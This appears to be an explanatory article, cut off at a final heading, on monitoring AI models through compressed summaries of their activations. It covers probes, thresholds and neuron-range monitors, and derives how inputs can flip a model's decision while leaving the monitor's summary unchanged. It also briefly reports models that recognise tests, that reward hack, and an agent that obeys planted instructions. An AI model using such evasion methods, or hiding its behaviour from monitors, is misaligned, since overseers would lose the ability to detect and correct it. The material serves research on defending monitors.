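# Monitoring AI models through compressed summaries of their hidden layers, and how adversarial inputs defeat it

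## What it means to monitor a model through a summary of its hidden layers

Activation monitoring is a way of supervising a neural network while it is in use. A small program takes some of the numbers the network computes between input and output, reduces them to a short summary, often a single score, and raises an alarm when the summary looks wrong. Engineers build such monitors for the camera systems of cars and drones. AI companies build them for language models, usually to catch requests for help with things like hacking. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the main tool, the *probe*, in 2016. It is a small classifier that predicts a label from a network's internal numbers. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers first used probes to find out what information a layer held, and only later as safety monitors.

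A monitor should track the model's *decision*, meaning the part of its behaviour that matters for safety, such as whether a chatbot complies or refuses, or which path a car plans. The summary is a stand-in for that decision, and how well it works depends heavily on where the inputs come from and who picks them.

### Layers and activations

A neural network processes its input in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the previous layer, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes on a new list, called the layer's *activation*. The layers between input and output are called "hidden" because users don't see their numbers. In a language model, every token (a word or piece of a word) has its own activation at every layer. The largest models have over 100 layers, according to the training organisation BlueDot Impact.

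An activation is a long list of numbers. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) studied four open models whose activations each hold between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, reports storing the activations of a single layer of the model Kimi K2 Thinking for three billion tokens, roughly half of English Wikipedia. Even after compression, they took up about 33 terabytes, or some 11 kilobytes per token.

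### Why developers look there

The usual way to monitor a language model is to read its text. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the typical arrangement, in which one advanced AI agent reviews the actions and written reasoning of another. Running the reviewing agent costs money and takes time at every step. Probes instead read the activations in the monitored model's hidden layers, so they "reuse representations already computed", in the words of Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026).

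The measured slowdowns are small. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) found that capturing one layer of a seven-billion-parameter model added no detectable delay to a single request and 0.067% when the model handled eight at once. These figures exclude the probe's own computation. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) found that running a complete probe beside Reflection AI's model Beam slowed output by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users, though the probe had an extra processor to itself.

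Developers also hope that activations will reveal what the output does not. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a system that translates Claude's activations into sentences. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, the translations contained signs that the model was treating the task as a test in 16% of cases, although Claude never wrote this. The share was 26% on a standard set of coding problems and under 1% in real conversations. The translations are sometimes wrong about plain facts, and Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, concede that nobody can check them against what the model "believes". They did find that the signs became rarer when they rewrote the tests to be more realistic. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward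 hacking* (2026) reports that probes caught cases of cheating that monitors reading the written reasoning had missed.

An activation is a fixed function of the text the model has processed so far, so it cannot contain information about what the model will do next that the full text lacks. Gao writes this as I(Y; A | O) = 0, where Y is the outcome, A is the activation and O is everything observable up to that moment, provided that O includes everything that went into A. A reader with unlimited computing power could work out any probe's score from the text alone. Real monitors have far less computing power, so activations may still help them. The quantity to measure is a summary's *incremental value*, meaning what it adds to a monitor that already has the model's inputs and outputs.

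### From thousands of numbers to a few

Compressing activations saves storage and speeds up monitoring. Speed matters because a monitor has to keep up with the model to stop a harmful answer as it is being written. People also cannot read raw activations, and translating each one into sentences takes hundreds of generated tokens, which Anthropic considers impractical for large-scale monitoring.

The shortage of labelled failures matters just as much. Tsatsos had 450 labelled prompts and several thousand numbers for each. When there are more numbers per example than examples, a classifier can nearly always find some combination that separates the examples perfectly by chance, so the designer has to restrict it. Most summaries are such restrictions. Below, *x* is an activation and *m* is its average over ordinary inputs.

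*Principal components* are the directions along which activations vary most. The summary keeps the coordinates *z*ₖ = *v*ₖ·(*x* − *m*) for the first few directions *v*ₖ and drops the rest. Finding these directions requires no labels, but the largest variation may be unrelated to the decision. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, tested a variant at OpenAI. They took the differences between the activations of pairs of passages, found the first principal component of those differences, and scored new passages by their position along it. They used labels only to determine which end meant "harmful".

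A *probe's score* is *s* = *w*·*x* + *b*, where training on labeled examples sets the weights *w* and the offset *b* to best separate the two classes. Bau Lab's *Auxiliary Models for Interpretability*, a university tutorial, gives the example of a probe that takes 768 numbers from a model's eighth layer and classifies "This movie was terrible" as negative with 98% confidence. The tutorial warns that this result shows the information can be extracted, not that the model uses it, and the same caution applies to every monitor of this kind. The probe also cannot detect any movement of *x* at right angles to *w*, because such movement does not change the score.

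Monitoring by *distance from normal activations* requires no examples of failure. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, *D*² = (*x* − *m*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*x* − *m*), where *x* is the set of activations being checked, *m* is the normal average, and *S* describes how activations normally vary together. A deviation counts for more in a direction where deviations are rare. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) survey this and related methods for cars and robots in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*. They point out that an unusual input doesn't always lead to an error, and that a network can also be wrong about a familiar picture.

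*Ranges of neuron values* are even simpler. The designer records the lowest and highest values, min*ᵢ* and max*ᵢ*, that each neuron's value *x*ᵢ takes during training, and the monitor raises an alarm if any *x*ᵢ falls outside its range. A coarser version stores only which neurons were on.

*Sparse learned features* come from a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which first turns *x* into a longer list. It represents *x* as a mixture of features from a large dictionary, only a few of which are active on any one input. Goodfire describes these features as semantically coherent, which makes them easier to interpret than raw neurons. Tillman and Mossing used a dictionary of about 512,000 features, with 64 active per token, and trained a classifier on the roughly one thousand features whose averages differed most between the two classes.

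Researchers still have to choose among these methods and layers by trial and error. Ferreira and colleagues found that different methods and layers worked best on different datasets, and that some methods did poorly when other researchers retested them. A monitor for text also needs a rule for combining the scores of what may be many thousands of tokens.

### Thresholds and error rates

A score becomes an alarm when it passes a threshold. Suppose that a monitor has scored ten requests to a chatbot:

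| Requests | Scores |
|---|---|
| Five harmful | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.35 |
| Five harmless | 0.95, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 |

With the threshold at 0.50, the monitor catches four of the five harmful requests and misses the one at 0.35. Its *false negative rate*, the share of harmful requests it misses, is 20%. It also flags the harmless request at 0.95, which might be "How can I kill a Python process?", a prompt from the XSTest collection that Tsatsos used. Its *false positive rate*, the share of harmless requests it flags, is also 20%. At a threshold of 0.33, the monitor catches all five harmful requests but flags two harmless ones. At a threshold above 0.95, it flags no requests, harmful or harmless.

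*AUROC* summarizes the ranking as the chance that a random bad case scores above a random good one, with ties counting half. The ten requests form 25 pairs of one harmful and one harmless request. The four top-scoring harmful requests each score above four harmless ones, and the last scores above three, so the AUROC is 19 out of 25, or 0.76. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, it is the same whether an operator can tolerate some false alarms or none, even though this monitor catches nothing when no false alarms are allowed.

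Gao tested a monitor based on average activations on an AI agent whose tool results contained planted instructions. The monitor ranked the runs in which the agent obeyed above the others with an AUROC of 0.92. But at a threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once in ten attempts. Gao had wanted 40 such cases and formally treats the sample as too small, though two more would hardly have changed the result.

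The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of attempts. If each of ten independent attempts at a harmless task has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. By Gao's calculation, a developer needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to choose a threshold and be 95% confident that no more than 5% of harmless cases will exceed it.

The detection rate at a stated false alarm rate is thus more useful than AUROC. Alfano and colleagues set their probe's threshold to flag at most 5% of the harmless transcripts reserved for that purpose. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model reading the text.

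### Inputs that someone has altered on purpose

An *adversarial input* is one that a person has changed, often slightly, to make a model or its monitor err. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of black lines painted on a road, which a car's vision system mistakes for a lane marking. In Gao's experiment, the adversarial input is text. The agent fetches data that should be ordinary but contains a command planted by a stranger, and sometimes the agent carries out the command.

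The dangerous case for a monitor is a *missed change*, in which an alteration to the input changes the model's decision but moves the summary too little to raise an alarm. Ordinary test data may contain few or no missed changes because nobody was trying to produce them. Finding them takes an *adaptive test*, in which testers use their knowledge of the monitor to choose inputs that might evade it.

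### Three claims about a monitor

People who say a monitor works may mean that its summary correlates with the decision on ordinary data, that the correlation holds after a distribution shift, or that it holds when an adversary chooses the inputs. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

This kind of monitoring works well on ordinary data. Gao used a probe to predict whether a small Llama model would refuse a request before the model had written a word. On 762 requests absent from the training data, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.91 for a baseline that used the text and a larger model's forecasts. At a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, the probe caught 71% of the refusals. Tsatsos's probes scored between 0.88 and 0.93 on kinds of XSTest prompt that they had not been trained on, while the best classifier using only the prompt's text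 scored 0.73. However, the XSTest labels record what a model *ought* to refuse, and Tsatsos did not measure what the models did. The result therefore shows how well the probes classify requests and is only indirect evidence about the models' decisions.

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to build a monitor and the data it receives in use, as when a pedestrian detector trained in summer is used in winter, when people wear coats. Results conflict on how well probes handle such shifts. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie et al., 2025) reports that probes trained on synthetic conversations had an average AUROC above 0.91 on real-world data of other kinds. The AUROC of Tsatsos's probes fell to between 0.67 and 0.84 on prompts from a different benchmark. Their threshold transferred much worse than their ranking, since a threshold set to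 catch 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the new set.

Updating the model is also a shift. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes that a monitor is tied to the internal geometry of one version. But Tsatsos found that probes kept almost all of their accuracy when applied unchanged to retrained successors of the same model, even though the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees.

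A monitor that is nearly perfect on ordinary data can fail on adversarial inputs. *SteeringFrames* (2026) studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes both images and text. One direction in the model's activations separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.55, close to guessing, when the accompanying image was altered to make the model comply. A monitor on the specific direction that the alteration targeted flagged at least 91% of prompts, but its operator would have to know which direction to monitor.

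Other evidence is more favorable to probes. *Activation Monitoring*, an abstract from 2024, reports that they withstood adversarial pressure better than text classifiers did, and that the two made unrelated errors, which is a reason to run both. Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that the security company Gray Swan had developed against Beam. When they counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the response, the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, those attackers had adapted to Beam, and the replay cannot show what they would have tried if the probe had been in place.

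## How an input can change the decision and leave the summary still

A model with three activations is enough to show how an input can change the decision without changing the summary, even when the two agree on nearly every ordinary input.

### An example with three activations

Suppose a layer has three activations, *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₃, which vary independently around zero and follow normal distributions (bell curves). The model refuses a request when the score *s* = *h*₁ + 20*h*₃ is positive and complies when it is negative. An engineer who doesn't know this formula looks for the direction in which the activations vary most, finds that it is *h*₁, and uses *h*₁ as the summary.

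| Activation | Standard deviation | Share of total variance | Weight in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ (the summary) | 10 | 99% | 1 |
| *h*₂ | 1 | 1% | 0 |
| *h*₃ | 0.1 | 0.01% | 20 |

This looks like a good choice on ordinary inputs, because the sign of the summary matches the decision on about 94% of them. The term 20*h*₃ has a standard deviation of only 2, against 10 for *h*₁, so *h*₁ usually determines the sign of *s*. When two normal quantities centred on zero have correlation ρ, their signs differ with probability arccos(ρ)/π. The correlation between *h*₁ and *s* is 10/√104, or 0.98, so their signs differ about 6% of the time.

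An input with *h*₁ = 5 and *h*₃ = 0 has a score of 5, so the model refuses. If *h*₃ changes to −0.26, the score drops by 5.2 to −0.2, and the model complies. The summary is exactly 5 in both cases, so no threshold on it can separate them.

The new value of *h*₃ is not very unusual, since about 1% of ordinary inputs lie at least that far from zero. With *h*₂ at zero, the squared Mahalanobis distance over all three activations would rise from 0.25 to 7.0, still below the 7.8 that about 5% of ordinary inputs exceed. But ordinary test data would rarely expose the problem, because only about 0.6% of inputs with *h*₁ = 5 have an *h*₃ low enough to reverse the decision.

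A tester might try random noise instead. A push of length 0.26 reverses the decision only if it points within about 16 degrees of the best direction, and in three dimensions about 2% of directions do. If the layer had seven more activations that didn't affect the decision, only about one random push in 700,000 would reverse it. In a layer with thousands of activations, a tester could try random pushes of this length for years without reversing the decision, and wrongly conclude that it was stable.

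Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) showed in *Robustness of classifiers* that if the boundary between two decisions is nearly flat, a random push has to be about √*d* times as long as the shortest push that changes the decision, where *d* is the number of dimensions. For one image classifier, that factor was about 400. Random noise strong enough to make the classifier label a cauliflower an artichoke was plainly visible in the picture.

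### The shortest hidden change

Changing the activations by δ changes a linear score from *s* to *s* + *g*·δ, where *g* is the score's gradient, the list of rates at which the score changes with each activation. In the example, *g* = (1, 0, 20).

Split *g* into two perpendicular parts, one along the directions that the summary keeps and one, written *g*⊥, along the directions that it drops. A change that leaves the summary still can only run along dropped directions, so for such a change *g*·δ = *g*⊥·δ. Bringing the score to zero requires *g*⊥·δ = −*s*. The product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so |*s*| ≤ ‖*g*⊥‖ ‖δ‖, and therefore

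‖δ‖ ≥ |*s*| / ‖*g*⊥‖.

A change along *g*⊥ in the direction that lowers |*s*| achieves this minimum length, and a slightly longer change in the same direction reverses the decision. In the example, *g*⊥ is (0, 0, 20) and the minimum is 5/20 = 0.25, so a change of −0.26 was enough. Fawzi and colleagues derive the same expression for a change restricted to any chosen set of directions.

Without the restriction that the summary stay fixed, the shortest change has length |*s*|/‖*g*‖, which here is 5/√401, or 0.2497. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) gives this standard result in its chapter on adversarial examples. The restriction makes the change only 0.1% longer.

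When the summary is a single score along a direction *w*, such as a probe's score, the extra length depends on the angle between *w* and *g*. If the cosine of that angle is *c*, the hidden change is 1/√(1 − *c*²) times as long as the unrestricted one. That is 2.3 times as long for a cosine of 0.9 and 7 times for 0.99. In the example, the cosine is only 0.05 even though the correlation between summary and score is 0.98, because correlation weights each direction by how much ordinary inputs vary along it, and an adversary's changes need not follow those proportions. For the same reason, a high AUROC on ordinary data is a poor guide to *c*.

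Longer summaries help less than one might expect. Fawzi and colleagues proved that the smallest change that flips a decision becomes about √(*d*/*m*) times as long when it is restricted to *m* randomly chosen dimensions out of *d*. A summary that kept 100 random directions out of 4,096 would therefore lengthen the hidden change by about 1%. To double its length, the summary would have to keep three quarters of the directions. In their tests on image classifiers, the results were within 10% of the formula on average, even when changes were restricted to 1% of the dimensions. But those tests changed the image rather than hidden activations, and engineers don't pick a summary's directions at random. A probe trained to predict the decision should line up with *g* better than a random direction would, but how much better has to be measured on each model.

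### Variance in real models

A single direction that holds 99% of the variance is realistic. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten language models and found that the first principal component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. The cause is a few very large values at a few positions in the text, which often depend little on what the text says. In Llama-3.1-8B they occur mainly at the first position, and leaving that position out cut the component's share from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%. An engineer who chose a summary by variance alone could end up monitoring these large values.

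The same quirk makes sparse learned features look more accurate than they are. A dictionary that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B reproduced 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component.

Directions with little variance can matter a lot to the output. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, removed the low-variance directions from the middle of GPT-2, a small language model, and measured its perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity rose from 47 to 524 when the model kept only the 64 of 768 directions that hold about 99% of the variance, and to 145 when it kept the 256 that hold about 99.9%. Salfati describes a direction's importance as its variance multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it. Principal components account only for variance, but the formula for the shortest hidden change uses sensitivity.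 Removing hundreds of directions at once is much cruder than making a small adversarial change, so the experiment shows only that the model depends on the information in those directions. It does not show an input changing a particular decision while the summary stays the same.

The way networks learn partly explains this. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to answer two unrelated yes-or-no questions about the same input, one easy and one hard. It answered both perfectly on new examples. In the last hidden layer, the easy answer accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard answer for about 5%, although the network read both from that layer in the same way. The leading principal components separated inputs clearly by the easy answer but hardly at all by the hard one. Whether a request is harmful may often be more like the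 hard question. Consistent with this, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that principal components did worse than most alternatives in recent benchmarks of concept detection and generally trail simple methods trained on labels.

### From activations to real inputs

An outside adversary controls only the model's input, such as an image or a text, and can change the activations only through it. The formula still applies, using the *Jacobian* *J*, a table of first derivatives. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which the *i*-th number of the summary changes with the *j*-th number of the input. Multiplying *J* by a small input change δ gives the summary's approximate change, *J*δ. The score changes by about *g*·δ, where *g* is now the score's gradient with respect to the input.

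To this approximation, a change δ leaves the summary unchanged if *J*δ = 0. With *k* numbers in the summary and *n* in the input, at least *n* − *k* independent directions satisfy this. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so a summary of ten numbers leaves at least 150,518 such directions. The shortest change that alters the decision but not the summary again has length |*s*|/‖*g*⊥‖, where *g*⊥ is the part of *g* at right angles to every row of *J*. Such a change exists unless *g* is a weighted sum of those rows.

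A network's first derivatives describe it only near the point where they are computed. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) uses a Jacobian to estimate how a small change in a language model's hidden state alters its output probabilities. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) stresses this limit and adds that an average of Jacobians over many prompts can misrepresent all of them. Petersen and Zech state when the estimate is exact for ReLU networks, a common type whose output is made of flat pieces joined at edges. The gradient must not be zero, and the change must end before it reaches the edge of the current piece. If the summary also comes from a ReLU network, the change must stay within one piece of that network too. Beyond the edge, the estimate may be wrong, and one has to run the network to find out what happens.

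An adversary facing a real monitor does not have to keep the summary perfectly still. The summary can move a little without crossing the threshold, or move a long way in the direction the monitor treats as harmless.

A permitted input must also be able to produce the change in the activations. Suppose that in the three-activation example every permitted change to the input moved *h*₁ a hundred times as far as *h*₃ and in the same direction. Starting from *h*₁ = 5, the decision could not reverse until the summary had fallen to about 0.8. A change in the activations that reversed the decision without moving the summary would still be mathematically possible, but no permitted input would produce it.

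Reachability, meaning whether any input can produce a given activation, matters most for text because a word can't be changed by a fractional amount. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) notes that prompts of limited length over a fixed vocabulary can reach only isolated points in the continuous space of activations. Researchers often change a model's behaviour by *steering*, which means adding a fixed vector to its activations. The paper proves that, under realistic assumptions, almost surely no prompt can produce a given steered activation. Even if the vector is chosen to force a match at one token, the match almost surely fails at the next. Searches on three open models found no prompt that reproduced the steered activations.

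Their result means that even when someone has reversed a decision by editing activations, there may be no prompt that reverses it. This is not evidence that a monitor is safe, because the result rules out only exact matches. An adversary just needs an input that changes the decision without triggering the alarm. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2026) reports such missed changes in language-model monitors, including activation probes.

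### When the summary has to move

A summary *z* is *sufficient* for the decision *D* if the decision depends only on the summary, meaning that some function *f* satisfies *D*(*x*) = *f*(*z*(*x*)) for every permitted input *x*. Changing the decision then always requires changing the summary. If the score itself depends only on the summary, *g*⊥ is zero and the formula has no finite solution.

Ordinary data cannot show that a summary is sufficient. If *h*₃ in the example never varied on ordinary inputs, the summary would always agree with the decision on those inputs, but moving *h*₃ by −0.26 would still reverse the decision. Petersen and Zech construct a similar case in which all the data lie along one line. Their classifier labels every point on the line correctly, but a small move off the line is enough to make it wrong.

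Sufficiency therefore has to come from how the model works. One option is to use the decision's own score as the summary, but this adds little or nothing for a monitor that already has the model's output. The other is to build the model so that everything passes through the summary. *Concept bottleneck* models try to do this by first computing a list of understandable concepts and then making their prediction from the list. Predictions get worse when the list is incomplete, so developers often add a second path around it. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) calls an unconstrained path of this kind "leak-prone". Such a path removes the guarantee of sufficiency, because the decision can change while the listed concepts stay the same.

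Closing the second path makes the model perform worse. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that predicts text from the sum of known concepts, unknown concepts it learned, and a remainder. The developers kept the remainder. Without it, the model's score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, levelled off at about 0.31 instead of 0.36, and its predictions of text were worse throughout training.

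Even a sufficient summary may move very little when the decision changes. The minimum movement depends on how steeply the score changes with the summary. A *Lipschitz constant* *L* bounds this steepness, meaning that the score never changes by more than *L* times the distance the summary moves. If an input's score is a margin *M* away from zero, the summary must move by at least *M*/*L* to change the decision. With a margin of 0.5 and an *L* of 50, that minimum is 0.01. If the summary normally varies by 1 from one input to the next, a monitor that reacted to shifts of 0.01 would raise alarms constantly. Petersen and Zech prove the corresponding bound for changes to the input.

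Flatter models would give better guarantees, but nobody knows how to make large ones both flat and capable. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) reports a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 145 million parameters and a steepness bound below 10 from input to output. It predicted 21% of tokens correctly in ordinary internet text. To match an unrestricted baseline's 39.4%, the bound had to rise to 10²⁶⁴. With a margin of 0.5, that bound guarantees the same decision only for input changes smaller than 5 × 10⁻²⁶⁵, which is far too small to be useful.

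However, such figures exaggerate the danger because they are upper bounds on the steepness, and the real value may be far lower. Petersen and Zech note that standard bounds grow exponentially with the number of layers, while the network may be much flatter around any given input. Tighter local bounds exist, including the interval calculations used in monitors built from neuron ranges.

### Whole layers and single tokens

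The complete, uncompressed state of a layer is a sufficient summary by construction. In a feedforward network, everything that reaches the output passes through every layer in turn. If an input change leaves every number in one layer unchanged, every later layer computes the same thing and the output stays the same. A change in the output therefore requires at least one number to change in every hidden layer. Compression breaks this guarantee. A connection that skips the layer also breaks it, unless the monitor reads what that connection carries.

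The complete state of a transformer layer includes the activations at every token, but a monitor often reads only one token's activation. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that the activation at a given position depends only on that token and the ones before it. If a monitor reads the activation at the tenth token, changing the thirtieth token leaves that activation identical. The change may still reverse the model's answer, because the model writes its answer after the last token.

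The last token differs from the others because every other token in the prompt can influence its activations. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that in a standard transformer language model, two different prompts almost surely produce different final activations at the last token. They found no exceptions in billions of comparisons on six models. The proof covers models that start from random weights and learn by gradient descent. It also assumes exact arithmetic, so rounding can in principle make the activations for two prompts identical.

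Taken literally, this theorem means that the last token's final activation identifies the whole prompt, and is therefore a sufficient summary of anything the model will do. Even a single score taken along a randomly chosen direction would almost never be exactly equal for two different prompts. But a monitor only detects differences large enough to cross a threshold, and the theorem puts no useful lower limit on the difference between two prompts that lead to opposite decisions. For text, then, the greater danger is that the summary changes too little to be distinguished from its ordinary variation, rather than not changing at all.

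### Excessive invariance

A network can also have the reverse fault, where the meaning of an input changes and the network does not react. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) named this *excessive invariance* in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They define it as a network producing the same values, either in a hidden layer or at the output, for two inputs that a person would label differently.

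Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated this with an image classifier that can run backwards, from its final numbers to a picture. They used it to construct images that looked like objects of different classes but gave exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes. The classifier was about as accurate as standard ones. A conventional network, ResNet-152, had the same weakness, though its outputs matched only approximately. In a simpler test, a network learned to tell points on a small sphere from points on a sphere ten times as wide, in 100 dimensions. It was right every time, but the researchers still found directions along which a point could move from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's answer.

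One explanation for this fault is that the usual training objective rewards a network for finding *some* features that predict the label and gives it no reason to use the others. Later work found similar behaviour in ordinary networks. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) reports continuous paths between images that look nothing alike, along which a classifier's confidence hardly changes.

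Excessive invariance needs a different remedy from a missed change, which a better summary of the same activations could reveal. Under excessive invariance, the decision stays the same when it should have changed, so a monitor that reports no change is correct even though the decision is wrong. If a complete hidden layer already has this invariance, no summary of that layer or of later ones can reveal the difference between the inputs, and the monitor would have to examine the input or an earlier layer.

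Reducing one of these faults can also worsen the other. Making a network less sensitive to small input changes protects it against those that shouldn't matter, but can make it ignore those that should. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that classifiers trained to resist small alterations were more vulnerable to ignoring meaningful changes than classifiers without such training.

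Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, measured this effect on handwritten digits. They used a classifier that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct original label for 87% of the test digits if no pixel changed by more than 0.4. Within that limit, they altered images so that people saw different digits. The classifier agreed with human labellers on 60% of the images altered by a program and 12% of those altered by hand. The guarantee held, but the original labels were now wrong for these images. A measure of change that matches human judgement could address this, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly.

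## Monitors built from neuron ranges, and what their proofs guarantee

The calculations so far show how a monitor can miss a change, but not whether a particular monitor can. Engineers have tried to answer this question with mathematical proofs for one family of monitors, made for vehicle camera systems.

These monitors were first designed to detect unfamiliar pictures rather than adversarial ones. A classifier has to choose among the classes it was trained on, and it may assign one of them a very high probability even when the picture belongs to none. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan demonstrated this in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (2023) by giving 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network trained only on handwritten digits. The network assigned about 4,000 of them to some digit with a probability of at least 0.95.

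### Patterns and ranges

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka proposed the first version in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018). They ran the training images through a trained network and recorded which neurons in a layer near the output were on (above zero) or off. For each class, the monitor stores the patterns of all correctly classified images. In use, it raises an alarm if a new image's pattern is not among those stored for the predicted class. The engineer can loosen this test by also accepting patterns that differ from a stored one in a few neurons.

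They tested this by monitoring a 40-neuron layer of a digit classifier that misclassified 1.19% of new images. The share of errors caught can be calculated from their other figures.

| Neurons allowed to differ | Images raising an alarm | Alarms where the network was wrong | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.7% | 16% |

The quietest setting thus misses about five errors in six, even though nobody was trying to evade it.

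In *Outside the Box* (2019), Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling replaced on-off patterns with each neuron's lowest and highest values. In their small example, the five training inputs of one class gave values between 0 and 0.04 for one neuron and between 0.27 and 0.39 for another. The monitor accepts a prediction of that class only if both neurons' values fall within these ranges. The check took less than a millisecond per image in their experiments, and the memory it needs doesn't grow with the training data.

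The ranges form a box, which also contains combinations of values that never occurred. If two neurons always rise and fall together, the box still accepts an input for which one is high and the other low. Henzinger and colleagues reduced this problem by sorting each class's activations into clusters and giving each cluster its own box. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) also records activations from wrong classifications, so that its monitor can output "uncertain".

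These monitors are guaranteed by construction never to raise an alarm on an input used to build them. But Henzinger and colleagues concede that an input may not belong to the class even if its activations lie inside the box.

### Widening the ranges

Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, tried such monitors on a laboratory race track, where a network planned a vehicle's path from camera images. The monitors raised too many false alarms because the training images could not cover every slight change in lighting. Cheng gives 1% as an example of an unacceptable false alarm rate, which at ten images per second means one false alarm every ten seconds on average.

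The remedy was to build a tolerance into the ranges. The engineer chooses a bound Δ on how much each number may change, either in the image or in an early layer. Every number *x*ᵢ computed from a training input then becomes an interval from *x*ᵢ − Δ to *x*ᵢ + Δ.

Interval arithmetic carries these intervals through the following layers. To find the lowest possible value of a weighted sum, it takes the low end of each interval that has a positive weight and the high end of each that has a negative weight. To find the highest, it takes the opposite ends. If the neuron replaces negative values with zero, any negative end of its interval also becomes zero.

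Each training input produces an interval for every neuron at the monitored layer. For each neuron, the monitor stores the range from the smallest lower bound to the largest upper bound across all training inputs.

Take a neuron that computes max(0, 0.6*a* − 0.4*b*), with two training inputs and Δ = 0.1:

| Training input | Neuron's value | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1, *b* = 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
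| *a* = 2, *b* = 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

A plain monitor would store the range 0.2 to 1.0, while the widened one stores 0.1 to 1.1. In the on-off version, a neuron whose interval spans the threshold may be on or off.

Interval arithmetic gives valid bounds on how far a neuron's value can move, but they are often wider than necessary. Suppose two neurons both equal *a*, which lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Their difference is always zero, yet interval arithmetic puts it between −0.2 and 0.2 because it treats the two as independent. These overestimates accumulate over the layers and make the monitor less sensitive than it could be. Other methods give tighter bounds, but Cheng used plain intervals.

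On the race track, the best plain monitor had a false alarm rate of 0.62%, and widening cut this to 0.125%. At ten images per second, that means one false alarm every 80 seconds instead of every 16. Cheng reports, without giving the rates, that the widened monitor still detected conditions missing from the training data about as often as before. These conditions included darkness, a construction site and ice on the track, but no adversarial inputs. Some monitors with no false alarms hardly ever raised an alarm.

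### The direction of the guarantee

Cheng proves that the widened monitor never raises an alarm on an input within Δ of a training input. The theorem does not cover the network's decision.

Suppose the car in the example brakes whenever the neuron exceeds 0.15. At *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 the neuron is at 0.2, so the car brakes. If someone changes the input to *a* = 0.92 and *b* = 1.08, the neuron falls to 0.12 and the car does not brake. Both numbers have moved by less than Δ, so the theorem guarantees that the monitor with the widened range will not raise an alarm. The plain monitor would have raised one, because 0.12 is below 0.2.

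Raising no alarm near a training input is correct only if the network's decision stays the same everywhere within Δ of that input, and establishing this requires a separate proof about the network. A larger Δ reduces false alarms but also enlarges the region in which the monitor cannot raise an alarm.

An adversary will usually start from an image outside the training set. If that image is further than Δ from every training input, the theorem does not determine whether the monitor will raise an alarm. Ferreira and colleagues expect adversarial inputs to fool generic monitors and recommend defences designed specifically for such inputs.

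### The property a safety user needs

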